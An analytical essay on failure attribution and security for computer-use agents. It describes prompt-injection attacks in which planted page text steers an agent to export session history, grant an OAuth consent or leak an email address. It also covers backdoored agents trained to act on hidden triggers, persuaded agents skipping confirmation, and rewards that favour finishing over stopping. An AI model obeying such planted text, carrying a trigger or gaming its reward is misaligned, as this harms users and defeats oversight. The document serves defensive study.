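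Persistent memory can cause problems at three stages. Giving an agent this memory is a deployment choice. If the agent misuses the memory during a live run, that is an operational failure, and if an update breaks the memory, that is a maintenance failure.

Engineers can use the stage to decide where to look first. When an agent's plans seem right but it picks the wrong tool or holds permissions its task doesn't need, Chen and colleagues recommend checking the permission scope, the tool registry and the isolation between sessions. When behaviour changes suddenly after an update, they recommend comparing versions and reviewing the installed extensions. The stage also helps identify who is responsible. Developers shape the model's behaviour, deployment teams connect it to accounts, users and operators handle approvals during a run, and the people who run extension registries control part of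 what changes afterwards.

### Why a failure at runtime can have an earlier cause

The framework's main argument is that a failure seen at runtime need not have a runtime cause. It has four premises.

1. A harmful action usually needs several conditions at once. A mistaken payment requires a wrong click, an account that can pay and no effective check in between.
2. People set some of those conditions before the run, when they choose training data, grant permissions or install an extension.
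3. An early condition can stay harmless until a later one joins it. A model that clicks carelessly costs nobody money until someone connects it to an account that can pay.
4. The same visible failure can follow from different sets of conditions.

If these premises hold, engineers can't tell where a failure started from when it appears, and fixing only the failed run may leave the origin in place. The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is supported by experiments in which a trigger planted during training changed an agent's behaviour only when it appeared later.

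The fourth has some direct evidence from agents that operate desktops. *cua-speedrun* (2026) points out that a task can fail because the model chose a wrong action or because the infrastructure carried out a correct action wrongly, and it presents a tool to tell the two apart. The tool uses a controlled desktop application that records every key press and mouse input it receives. It also checks whether a click hit its target and whether typed text matches the request. If the model asked for the right click and the application received a different one, the fault is in the infrastructure, and retraining the model would not fix it.

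*GUI vs. CLI* (2026) compares 80 failed runs by an agent that worked from the screen with 80 by one that worked through packaged commands. Gaps in those commands, such as a missing function, accounted for 93.8% of the command-line failures. The screen failures were errors in carrying out a workflow (61.3%) or in finding the right control (38.7%). Choosing an interface is part of deployment, so the result fits the view that deployment shapes which failures appear later. However, the command-line runs used GPT-5.5 and the screen runs used GPT-5.4, so the interface may not explain the whole difference.

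Much research on locating agent failures examines only the run itself. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the earliest step in a transcript whose error ultimately makes the system fail. A run can contain hundreds of steps, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls tracing them by hand prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency. Methods that search only the transcript can at best find a step such as "the agent clicked Upload", so they can't identify a permission that someone granted a month earlier.

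Chen and colleagues then say that the best control is usually the earliest one that still acts on the failure mechanism. This doesn't follow from the four premises, because an early fix protects more future runs but may be slower or less certain. Retraining a model to avoid payment icons could take months and would still leave some errors, whereas a harness rule that refuses payments works on the next run. In many of the framework's examples, the early fix is a narrower permission, which is also more certain than watching the run. When the early fix is better training, an engineer may have to choose between protecting more future runs and having a faster or more certain fix.

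### Three classes of failure

Alongside the stages, Chen and colleagues sort risks by how they take effect. They name three classes.

In scope overreach, the agent goes beyond the task the user set, with no strong evidence that anything has replaced its goal. In objective corruption, attacker-controlled content, memory, tools or training signals have come to determine the agent's dominant goal. In environmental misbinding, the agent's goal appears intact, but something in the observation, execution or permissions leads to an unsafe result.

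The decision rule tests for three classes of failure in a fixed order. If attacker-controlled material has become the goal the agent acts on, the failure is objective corruption. If the goal appears intact but the link between observation, action and authority has redirected the outcome, the failure is environmental misbinding. If neither clearly holds and the main problem is unnecessary action or data collection, the failure is scope overreach.

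A failure's class is separate from where the failure starts. An attack can enter through what the agent reads, through its memory or plan, or through the interface that carries out its actions. Indirect prompt injection places instructions in content the agent reads while doing a task for its user. It can result in objective corruption or environmental misbinding, depending on what the agent then does.

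### The invoice attack

Chen and colleagues apply the rule to an agent that a user has asked to download one invoice from a customer portal. A malicious banner on the page contains an instruction to export the full session history for troubleshooting. The agent has broad permission to upload files to the cloud, and uploads don't require approval. The history leaves the user's machine, and the diagnosis depends on how that happened.

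| What happened | Class | Recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made the banner's instruction its plan | Objective corruption | Separate trusted from untrusted sources, vet tools, filter their outputs, keep memory clean |
| The agent still aimed to fetch the invoice, but the broad permission and missing approval let an unsafe export through | Environmental misbinding | Check actions before they run, confirm that the screen hasn't changed, narrow the permissions, log which target each action reached |
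| Without clear steering by an attacker, the agent read the task too broadly and exported extra files | Scope overreach | Define the task narrowly, ask for confirmation sooner, limit memory and data collection |

The second row is the hard one to classify. An agent sent only to get an invoice has no obvious reason to export a session history. Perhaps it clicked a control labelled "Download" that started the export, which would be a clear misbinding. Or it may have taken the banner as true and exported the history as a step towards getting the invoice. In that case the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, but the attacker has supplied one of the steps, and the rule leaves unclear whether a step counts as an "operative goal".

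A log of clicks won't show where a failure started. The agent's written reasoning might help, but Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, decline to assume that this reasoning faithfully represents what happens inside the model.

An engineer can learn more by rerunning the task with one thing changed, such as removing the banner. If the exports stop, the banner probably caused them. If they continue, overreach is the more likely explanation. Agents vary between runs, so a few reruns prove little. This test also can't distinguish the first row from the second, since the banner may have played a part in both.

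The class matters less for the immediate repair than it seems from the table, because removing the upload permission would have stopped the export in all three variants. The diagnosis still matters because removing the permission does not correct the agent's underlying behavior. An agent that adopts instructions from banners will still obey a banner that asks for something it is allowed to do, and an overreaching agent will still collect files that nobody requested.

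### Whether the rule always moves blame upstream

Almost any failure could have been constrained at an earlier stage. The user could have watched the run, the deployment team could have withheld the upload permission, and the developer could have trained the model to ignore banners. If we took "could still have been constrained" literally, we would trace nearly every failure back to creation, and the stages would be useless for telling failures apart.

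Chen and colleagues apply the rule differently. They list safety training among the defences against prompt injection, so developers could constrain the risk during creation, yet they place it under operation. They seem to assign each risk to the stage that is its main source. This stops the regress, but it relies on a judgement about importance rather than timing, and two engineers may judge differently.

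The two readings can give different answers for the same incident. Suppose a supplier redesigns its portal and swaps the icons for downloading and paying. An agent that worked for months now pays an invoice instead of downloading it. The stage test places the failure in maintenance, because the main driver is a change after release. But the earliest-stage rule places it in deployment, because the deployment team could have denied the agent permission to pay. Both answers lead to a useful repair. The first leads to retesting the agent when the portal changes, and the second to removing a permission that the task never needed. An incident report could record both the stage at which the condition entered and the earliest stage at which someone could reasonably have contained it.

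*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collects 220 failed runs from three agent systems, uses almost the opposite stopping rule. It places a failure at the earliest point where it becomes inevitable, which may come well after the first mistake. If one component invents a fact and a later component is supposed to catch such errors but misses this one, the failure is assigned to the later component, because the system could still have recovered until then.

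Under this rule, a careless approval would be to blame for the invoice attack if the deployment had included an approval step. Without one, there was no assigned check to miss, and an earlier action would still be to blame. The recoverability rule therefore identifies the part that failed in a duty it already had. The earliest-stage rule can also identify a duty that nobody was assigned, which is more useful when a team is redesigning a deployment.

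### Incidents that fit more than one class

In the framework's reference table, four of the nine risks fall into two classes: prompt injection, drifting plans and poisoned memory, privacy exposure, and stale controls after release. All four belong to operation or maintenance, while the risks listed under creation and deployment have one class each. Scope overreach appears only alongside objective corruption. The classes are therefore least distinct in live runs, where engineers are most likely to encounter a failure and need to diagnose it.

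Chen and colleagues accept that some incidents have more than one dominant path, and say the decision rule is meant to help place controls and won't remove every ambiguous case. That is a fair defence if choosing the wrong class does little harm, but the fixed order of the questions can hide a useful control. When an attacker's instruction has taken over and the permissions are also too broad, the rule classes the incident as objective corruption. The controls listed for that class don't include least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its present task needs. An engineer who used only that list could improve the separation of sources and leave the upload permission in place. Chen and colleagues' general advice to limit permissions in any open deployment would catch the omission.

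Other researchers handle the overlap differently. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) sorts the mistakes of screen-operating agents into 11 types and allows several labels per mistake, reasoning that one mistake often has several root causes. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) gives each of 3,037 failed browser runs exactly one of six labels. A single label is easier to defend there because most of the evidence is directly observable. The classifier uses the agent's final action, repeated actions, error count and failed checks, along with keywords in its final reasoning. One group of labels covers runs that the agent ended while a required change was still missing. These labels record how a run failed but don't identify the origin of the failure. A team could reasonably use one label for the manifestation and several for the origin.

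### Whether independent raters would agree

Chen and colleagues report no test in which people independently applied their rules to the same incidents. The framework has four stages, three layers and three classes, so a rater could place an incident in any of 36 combinations. If raters regularly chose different ones, the diagnosis would depend on the rater.

Related studies found different levels of agreement about what caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, annotators first labelled the failed runs independently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the decisive step. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the steps that caused failure in 289 runs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. Some disagreements came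 from different ideas of the right approach. For example, one expert expected the agents to search the web first, while another accepted starting with code.

Both studies used the same task sources and had two agent systems in common, so the instructions to the raters may explain part of the contrast. The first team used an explicit stopping rule, while In and colleagues deliberately gave no guiding perspective. The measures aren't directly comparable, but the pattern suggests that a precise rule helps, so Chen and colleagues have reason to choose between "earliest stage" and "main source".

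Discussing the definitions also helps raters agree. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which examines failures of language models rather than computer-use agents, two annotators labelled cases independently, discussed the definitions and then measured their agreement again. Agreement was 71.4% on one batch of 21 cases before the discussion, and afterwards it was 88.2% on one set of labels and 83.3% on another. A similar trial of the architecture-lifecycle framework would take little effort. Researchers who don't measure agreement can't say how reliable their labels are. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own labels for mobile agents, where one person reviewed each run once. That study lets its annotator answer "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, an option that the three attribution classes lack.

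Raters also need better records. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* examines an earlier collection of 184 failures whose logs held only the agents' outputs, and concludes that developers couldn't reliably locate the cause in at least 21% of them. In tests on the paper's own collection, an AI given the full record identified the right component 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the agent system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Low scores of this kind, according to In and colleagues, partly reflect benchmarks that accept a single answer where several are reasonable. Applying the framework requires more than even the full records contain, because evidence about training data or a permission decision usually lies outside the run.

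Chen and colleagues describe the framework as a heuristic lens, not a formal causal model, a security proof or a set of mutually exclusive categories. They also say that unrequested help, silent goal drift and data theft induced by an attacker may look alike from the outside, and they call for better tracing of sources and causes.

Agreement between two raters would not prove that a diagnosis is correct, since both could make the same mistake. A stronger test would be to repair the diagnosed stage in some deployments and a different stage in others, then compare how often the failure returns.

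### What other schemes help an engineer decide

Three other surveys divide the same field along different lines. Jones and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, name seven risks:

- deceptive interfaces;
- code execution assembled from harmless-looking steps;
- exposure of the agent's reasoning;
- bypassed human confirmation;
- indirect prompt injection;
- confusion between the user's identity and the agent's;
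- harmful or privacy-violating content.

They base the list on attacks that they tried against OpenAI's Operator and several internal systems.

*JARVIS or Ultron?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 124 papers and lists eight threats that arise within the agent and eight that come from outsiders. It records the source of each threat and the component it affects, and matches the threats with 14 kinds of defence. Wu and Yang organise their analysis by six technical functions: observation, grounding, planning, memory, execution and verification. They also argue for treating web, mobile and desktop agents separately.

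| Scheme | What it helps an engineer decide | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture-lifecycle framework | Which stage to investigate and who should repair it | How to settle cases that fit several stages or classes |
| Seven risks | Which attacks to try before release and which design principles answer them | Who introduced the weakness, and when |
| *JARVIS or Ultron?* | Which kinds of defence exist for a known threat | Which of those defences work best |
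| Wu and Yang | Which technical function to inspect, and whether evidence from another platform applies | Who has the authority to change it |

One attack by Jones and colleagues shows how the schemes differ. A harmless-looking button led the agent to trigger a simulated payment that it couldn't see. The researchers count this case as evidence for four of their seven risks, including deceptive interfaces and bypassed confirmation. Under the attribution rule of Chen and colleagues, it has one class, environmental misbinding, because the agent's goal never changed. Its stage is less clear, because the agent had payment authority from deployment but also acted on a view of the page that didn't match what the click would do, which is an operational problem. Counting the case under four risks does no harm in testing, since each risk suggests another test, but someone assigning the repair needs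 a narrower classification. OpenAI has since changed Operator in response to the findings, so the case is better evidence about a type of weakness than about current products.

The lookup in *JARVIS or Ultron?* is useful earlier, when a team knows the threat and wants to see its options. Five of the 14 kinds of defence list prompt injection as a target, while only one lists difficulty in understanding and grounding interface elements. The survey does not test how well the defences work, so the higher count doesn't mean that prompt injection is better solved.

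Wu and Yang give verification its own entry, whereas Chen and colleagues split it between decision and operation. The separate entry helps a team whose agent reports success without checking, because it prompts them to write a postcondition, a statement that must be true after an action. In the invoice task, one postcondition might be that the right file is in the downloads folder, and another that the account balance hasn't changed.

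### Diagnosis and enforcement

All four schemes are diagnostic. They help people work out where to look, but they reduce harm only when someone acts on the diagnosis. An enforced architecture blocks actions in code. If the harness blocks every upload, the session history stays on the machine even when the model has accepted the banner's instruction and nobody has diagnosed the problem.

The same safeguard can fall on either side of this line. In many agents, the model itself judges whether an action is sensitive enough to need the user's confirmation. Jones and colleagues found that misleading content could persuade agents to skip that step, and they conclude that such confirmation is a probabilistic signal rather than a firm boundary. They recommend that the model report risks and that software outside it use fixed rules to decide whether the action may run. An engineer who reads "add confirmation"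 in a diagnosis therefore needs to know which component will enforce it.

Chen and colleagues propose five measures as a conservative baseline for open deployments. They drew the list from patterns that recur in safer systems. Their survey includes no experiment that adds or removes one measure at a time, so each measure is best treated as a claim that evidence could weaken.

| Measure | What it requires | What would count against it |
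|---|---|---|
| Constrained action interfaces | Narrow, auditable operations for high-impact actions | Agents cause as much harm through narrow operations as through free clicking |
| Provenance-aware mediation | User instructions, retrieved content, tool outputs and on-screen text stay distinguishable by source | Agents obey planted instructions just as often when the sources carry labels |
| Sandboxed and scoped authority | Limits on files, networks, tools and accounts before release | Harm is no rarer or milder under narrow permissions, or useful tasks become impossible |
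| Runtime verification and escalation | Checks after actions, previews of plans, and approval that depends on impact | Checks miss harmful actions, or users approve nearly everything |
| Continuous assurance | New tests after changes, review of extensions, updated detectors | Retesting rarely finds a fault before users do |

Scoped authority is the easiest of the five to enforce, since an operating system or a server can refuse a request whatever the model outputs. Chen and colleagues want provenance labels so that the model and the operator can inspect where an instruction came from, but labels are weaker on their own because they block nothing unless code acts on them. Continuous assurance is a routine that people have to maintain.

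The survey also claims that the measures depend on one another. Restricting an agent's actions doesn't resolve its confusion about whose instructions to follow, labels don't narrow broad permissions, and runtime checks become outdated as interfaces change. These gaps are plausible, and together they are a good argument against relying on one defence. They don't show that a deployment needs all five measures, or how much protection it would lose by leaving one out.

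## Failures introduced during training

Some failures begin in training, when a model learns which parts of a screen to rely on, when to stop and check, and which actions are routine. Chen and colleagues note that these failures often go unnoticed until the agent has real authority. Testing can miss them because developers may test on the same kind of interface they trained on, with scripts that check only the final result. A poisoned model is even harder to detect because the attacker trains it to behave normally unless a particular trigger appears.

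### Grounding habits and the observation channel

Developers can teach grounding by pairing a description such as "the Save button" with the right target on a recorded screen. The target may be an element in the page's code or a point in a screenshot, and the model learns to depend on whichever kind it was trained on. A model trained on page code can do well on web benchmarks but fail over a remote desktop, which sends only an image. Chen and colleagues call this observation-channel mismatch. The mismatch also occurs when a model trained on screenshots ignores page structure that would have made it more precise.

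ComponentBench, from August 2026, measures how much the channel can matter. Guan and colleagues built 30 short tasks for each of 97 types of web component, 2,910 in total. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the specifications, Claude Code built the pages, and a person completed every task twice to confirm it worked. A script checks the committed state, so an agent that picks the right date but doesn't press "Apply" fails. People took 4.8 seconds on average, and agents had up to 20 steps.

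The table gives the percentage of tasks passed. In Pixel mode, the model sees a screenshot and answers with coordinates. Set-of-Marks adds numbered labels to the elements in the screenshot, and AX-tree supplies the accessibility tree along with the screenshot. In both of these modes, the model picks an element by its identifier. Browser-Use is a separate framework that also supplies page code and allows up to four actions per step, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

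| Model | Pixel | Set-of-Marks | AX-tree | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4 | 87.1 | 89.6 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8 | 77.0 | 81.5 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3 | 73.5 | 77.7 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9 | 78.5 | 83.1 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5 | 54.4 | 77.0 | 78.8 |

GPT-5 mini scored 34 points lower with Pixel than with AX-tree, while GPT-5.4 scored two points higher. Differences in training may explain this, but Guan and colleagues didn't vary the training. Their results show how much a mismatch between a model's training and its interface could lower its score, but not how many real failures such mismatches cause. Even UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained for screen control, passed only 12.6% of the tasks in its own pixel-only harness.

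A developer who tests only on uncluttered pages may choose the wrong input mode. On these pages, GPT-5.4 passed 86.1% of tasks in Pixel mode and 81.6% in AX-tree mode. With medium clutter, it passed 72.6% in Pixel mode and 82.3% in AX-tree mode.

The type of component matters as much as the channel. These averages cover the same six models, again in percent.

| Component family | Pixel | Set-of-Marks | AX-tree | Browser-Use |
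|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag-and-drop and workspace | 57.4 | 31.8 | 72.1 | 29.7 |
| Sliders and other continuous inputs | 56.2 | 53.9 | 53.8 | 74.0 |
| Advanced text and code editors | 46.4 | 49.7 | 67.8 | 83.6 |
| Date and time | 59.4 | 65.8 | 76.2 | 83.4 |
| Buttons, links and navigation | 83.1 | 89.9 | 96.1 | 97.3 |

The hardest single components were resizable columns (24.4% across all modes), window splitters (38.3%) and sliders with two handles (39.9%). People need fewer than two steps on average for each.

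Many of these failures happen after the agent has found the right control. In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a server's load meter to 42%. It chose the correct meter from the start, so it would have passed a test that only required pointing at the meter. But the bar was about 100 pixels wide, which made each pixel worth roughly one percentage point. The agent kept missing and ran out of steps with the meter at about 28%.

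ScreenSpot-Pro tests how well models point to targets in high-resolution professional software. Chen and colleagues cite it as a sign that small targets remain difficult even for models that look competitive on other interface tests. Image size is probably part of the reason. Guan and colleagues followed Anthropic's advice and resized each screenshot to 1,024 by 768 pixels for Claude Opus 4.6. At that size, a 16-pixel icon from a display 3,840 pixels wide would be about four pixels across.

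Opus 4.6 passed 65.4% of a harder set of 912 ComponentBench tasks in Pixel mode, the highest pass rate of the three models tested. Its successful runs averaged 67 seconds, compared with seven seconds for a person. Newer models may well do better. Guan and colleagues also say their setup may underestimate how well agents perform in their developers' own software, partly because the setup showed no mouse cursor.

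### Rewards that favour finishing

Many developers also train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a reward makes successful behaviour more likely. A simple calculation shows how this could teach an agent to continue when it should stop. Suppose the agent has probability p of having selected the right invoice action. If success earns 1 and everything else earns 0, continuing is worth p and stopping to ask is worth nothing. Continuing is then the better choice even at p = 0.1. If a wrong payment cost L points, continuing would be worth p − (1 − p)L, and the agent would do better to stop whenever:

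p < L / (1 + L)

With L = 9, it should stop unless it is at least 90% sure.

An agent rewarded for success can still gain from checking its work. Let success earn 1 point, p be the probability that the agent is right, r be the probability that a check repairs a mistake, and c be the penalty for checking. A check raises the expected reward when (1 − p)r > c. An agent that is 95% sure and can repair 80% of its mistakes gains an average of 0.04 points from a check with no penalty, but if the extra steps carry a penalty of 0.05, skipping the check gives a higher expected reward. Checking also earns nothing when the grader can't detect the mistake, such as an unwanted payment that the grading script doesn't test for.

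Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which reward design changed how efficiently agents acted and how often they completed tasks. They suggest, as their own inference, that rewarding speed and few actions without also rewarding confirmation or recovery may create a "convenience bias" before release.

Demonstrations could have a similar effect, because synthetic ones can contain too many runs without the hesitation, confirmation and recovery that recordings of people often include. Sager and colleagues found that developers increasingly use behaviour cloning, which trains a model to imitate recorded actions, so the choice of recordings matters more.

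The evidence on the accuracy of the rewards themselves is better. Writing a grading script for every task takes a lot of work, so many developers use another AI model as the judge. *CUARewardBench* (Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) compared such judges with human labels on 272 OSWorld runs and 346 individual steps. Human labelers counted a run as a failure if it left harmful side effects.

When the best single judge called a run successful, it was right 82.9% of the time, so about one in six of the runs it would have rewarded had failed. On individual steps, no single judge exceeded 69.5%, although the sample deliberately included bad steps that looked reasonable. Training on such verdicts would reward work that only looks finished. In one run that a judge accepted, the agent had left the last few characters of a line without the requested strike-through. In another, the user had asked for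 larger text and the agent magnified the whole screen.

The team reduced these errors by combining three judge configurations and accepting only unanimous verdicts. Positive verdicts were then right 89.8% of the time and negative ones 93.3%, but the figures imply that the judges gave no verdict on about a third of the runs. The team had not yet tested this method in training.

*CUARewardBench* leaves out impossible tasks, so it doesn't test whether judges give agents credit for stopping when they should. It also doesn't measure what agents learn from the judges' mistakes. To test for haste directly, a developer could train two copies of one agent, reward only one copy for checks and justified stops, and compare how often each continues when the right invoice is missing.

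### Deliberate poisoning

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, then does what an attacker trained it to do. The attacker can create the backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data or by manipulating the training process.

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Ghost Hand*, trained a backdoor into agents that operate phones. The backdoor activates only when a certain kind of user request coincides with a certain action history, screen state or point in the task. The agent then adds a harmful action, such as leaking private data, and carries on with the user's task. Training separated the model's internal representations of triggered and normal cases while keeping its ordinary answers close to the originals.

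On two phone benchmarks, the main test model produced the attacker's chosen action in at least 99.7% of triggered cases. Cheng and colleagues report that normal performance fell by only about 1%. That fits two of their three test settings, but in the third, which used broader instructions, the share of steps with the right type of action fell from 86.0% to 82.9%. A buyer with no clean copy for comparison could easily miss even that drop. Earlier attack methods had lowered normal performance by more than 20 points.

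In *SlowBA*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated an attack that slows an agent down. They first taught the model to write very long reasoning that still ended in the correct action, then used reinforcement learning to reward length only when a trigger was present. The trigger was an ordinary-looking pop-up, such as a website's request to send notifications. The attack made the agent's responses much longer and slower but largely preserved its accuracy. Such delays can still cause failures, because a late click can miss a deadline or land after the page has changed.

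Chen and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that objective corruption can begin in training. *SlowBA* is a poor example of this, because the agent still pursues the user's goal and usually chooses the right action.

The attacks require different kinds of access.

| Study | Access during training | What activates the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| *Hidden Ghost Hand* | Control of the training data and method, then release of the model | A matching request and stage of the task, with no need to alter the screen |
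| *SlowBA* | Ability to fine-tune an existing agent on some poisoned examples, then publish it | A pop-up on the screen |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Ability to place documents in the text used for initial training | An ordinary string of text in the agent's input |

The first two attacks mainly threaten people who download a model from an untrusted publisher or use one through a malicious provider. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that can affect a model even when its developer is honest. Poisoning 0.1% of the initial training text created a backdoor that survived three later stages of training and made a command-line agent run a malicious command. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the backdoor still worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single trial with a small model. By the same ratio, 0.1% is about 500,000 documents, which would be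 a lot for an outsider to plant. The experiment didn't test agents that work from screenshots, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

Common defences gave limited protection against the phone backdoor. Further training on clean data reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 80.6%, and removing selected parts of the network reduced it to 92.3%. Cheng and colleagues' own method, which has the agent reflect on its action, reduced exact matches with the attacker's action to 22.1%. But the agent still chose the attacker's type of action 87.5% of the time, so the 22.1% figure may overstate the protection.

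### The wrong one of two similar buttons

Suppose an agent is asked to download an invoice but clicks the neighbouring "Pay" icon. The model may have located the wrong icon, planned to pay, or aimed correctly at a page that then changed. An engineer can start to tell these causes apart by logging the target the model named, the screenshot it received, the coordinates it gave and the element that received the click.

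| Explanation | Target the model named | Icon at those coordinates in its screenshot | Icon that received the click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor grounding | Download | Pay | Pay |
| Bad plan | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Changed screen | Download | Download | Pay |

A harness that converts coordinates incorrectly can produce the same pattern as a changed screen, so the engineer also needs a record of the mouse input, like the one *cua-speedrun* keeps.

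The target the model named in its written reasoning is weaker evidence than the other entries, because that reasoning may not reflect what drove its choice. A better test is to freeze a copy of the page, swap the two icons and run the step several times. If the agent keeps clicking the same place, it is probably relying on position. If it clicks "Pay" in its new place, it has probably misunderstood the icon or the task. If it clicks "Download" in both layouts, a changed screen or a harness fault becomes a more likely cause of the original error.

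In one of Guan and colleagues' case studies, an agent made a clear grounding error. It had to drag the role "Editor" into another list, but its coordinates fell on the row above, so it moved "Admin" instead. Another agent had to reorder cards to match a reference panel. It misread the panel, decided that the cards already matched, and spent all 20 steps repeating that the task was done. The misreading caused what looked like a planning failure.

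Such diagnoses are uncertain even with full logs. Guan and colleagues had a separate AI reviewer challenge their explanations of 20 failed runs, and the review changed the category of five.

Even a confirmed grounding error may come from the deployment setup rather than from training. The deployment team may have shrunk the screenshots too far or left out the accessibility tree. If the same model clicks correctly once it can select elements by identifier, the team can fix the problem without retraining.

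### What tests before release can catch

Chen and colleagues recommend that developers test agents on suites of harmful tasks, such as OS-Harm and CUAHarm, before deciding whether to release them. These suites can expose an agent that carries out dangerous requests or treats high-impact actions as routine, but they cover only the kinds of risk their designers included. ST-WebAgentBench adds policy violations, and OS-BLIND adds harmless-sounding instructions where the context, or the way the agent divides up the task, hides the danger. For example, a request to share a project folder could be dangerous if the folder contains passwords.

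Passing one of these suites is weak evidence about rare failures. If an agent makes a harmful mistake once in 200 runs on average, a suite of 150 independent runs has only about a 53% chance of catching it. The result may not carry over if the deployed agent gets a different observation channel or works on more cluttered pages. Developers can reduce this risk by testing with the harness and screen size that customers will use. They can detect haste by including tasks where the right action is to stop, and by having the grader check for unwanted changes as well as the requested result.

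Backdoors are the hardest of these failures to catch with a test suite, because a suite that never presents the trigger tests only the model's normal behaviour. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that a backdoor can stay dormant until the agent reaches a particular context or stage of tool use. A suite that included the pop-up that triggers *SlowBA* could still miss the attack if it recorded whether the clicks were correct but not how long they took. A buyer therefore also needs to know who trained the model and on what data.

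## Permissions and access to the user's accounts

A badly trained model can only do damage through the accounts and tools that someone connects it to. This connection, called authority binding, is separate from the model's capability. A model has the same skills in an empty virtual machine as in a browser signed in to the user's email and bank, but a wrong click can move money only in the browser.

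Most of an agent's authority in a browser comes from the session. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) defines the session as the browser state, including cookies, that authenticates the agent's requests as the user's. A website stores a cookie in the browser when the user logs in, and the browser sends it with later requests. The website receives the same cookie whether the user or the agent clicked, so the agent doesn't need a password. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) call this kind of permission "ambient authority", which comes with every action whether or not the task needs it.

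A rough calculation shows why authority matters separately from the model's resistance to attack:

expected loss per task = chance of a harmful action × damage the action can do

If attackers can hijack 1% of an agent's tasks and each hijacked agent can empty a $20,000 account, the expected loss is $200 per task. If the bank or the browser limits the agent to one $50 payment, the expected loss falls to 50 cents, although the model is no harder to fool. Vardanyan argues that even a 1% vulnerability rate is unacceptable for an agent with full access to banking, email and company systems, and that code should set the limits instead of the model's judgement. The calculation supports him, but it also shows that much of the risk comes from giving the agent full access.

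### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its own permissions on the attacker's behalf. The attacker doesn't log in or learn a password. An agent that pays the wrong invoice through its own error isn't a confused deputy, because no attacker tricked it.

Meng and colleagues analyse an attack of this kind on OpenAI's Operator. A user asks the agent to investigate an issue in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can post. The attacker's post directs the agent to Hacker News, a discussion site where the user is logged in. The agent reads the user's private email address there and sends it to a site the attacker controls. The attacker had no authority to see the address and relied on the agent's. The next section covers how text on a page can steer a model in this way, but the agent's authority determines what it can reach once steered.

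*The Agent Clicks Approve*, published in October 2026, describes a variant in which the agent grants a new permission. The user asks only for a summary of a billing update. A note planted on the page directs the agent to a consent screen on another site and encourages it to accept the default. If the agent accepts, it authorises a connection the user never mentioned, and removing the note afterwards doesn't necessarily cancel the permission.

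### The boundary between websites

Browsers already have a rule that stops one website from using the user's login to read another. The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, prevents a script on a page from reading data that belongs to a different origin. An origin has three parts: the scheme (http or https), the host name and the port, a number that identifies a service on the server. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write the origin of a page w as:

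o(w) = (scheme(w), host(w), port(w))

A script on one web page may read data from another page only if both have the same origin, meaning the same scheme, host and port. The http and https versions of a page therefore have different origins. The rule also covers iframes, which display one page inside another, so an advertisement from another origin framed in a webmail page can't read the emails around it.

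The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not the user's own actions. A user can copy an account number from the bank's page and paste it into a forum, and the browser allows this as the user's choice. The browser treats an agent's actions the same way. The agent reads the bank's page from a screenshot or the accessibility tree, keeps the text in its history and types it into the next page. The browser doesn't block this because no script has read data across origins. If an attacker's text on the second page prompts the agent to do this, the attacker gets data that the policy would have denied to a script.

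In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated data theft and session confusion in agentic browsers. It did not name the browsers because the vendors had declined coordinated disclosure. Its main advice to developers was to extend the same-origin policy to agents.

### Seven browsers, early 2026

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested how seven agentic browsers handle this boundary, using the latest stable versions in late January and early February 2026. Their test pages held harmless facts about someone called Alice. The outer page said that she likes cats, and a frame from another origin said that she likes horses. If the agent mentioned horses when asked about Alice's favourite animals, it had read the frame.

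| Browser agent | Reads frames from another origin | Reads tabs from another origin | Reads passwords shown as dots | Types into pages for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
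| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | No | Asks to switch to Agent Mode |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

A "yes" means that at least one attempt worked. When an agent didn't do something, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried at least three times in fresh chats, but they often couldn't tell whether the software prevented the action or the model declined it. This matters because a better-written attack may get past a refusal but can't give the agent a tool it lacks.

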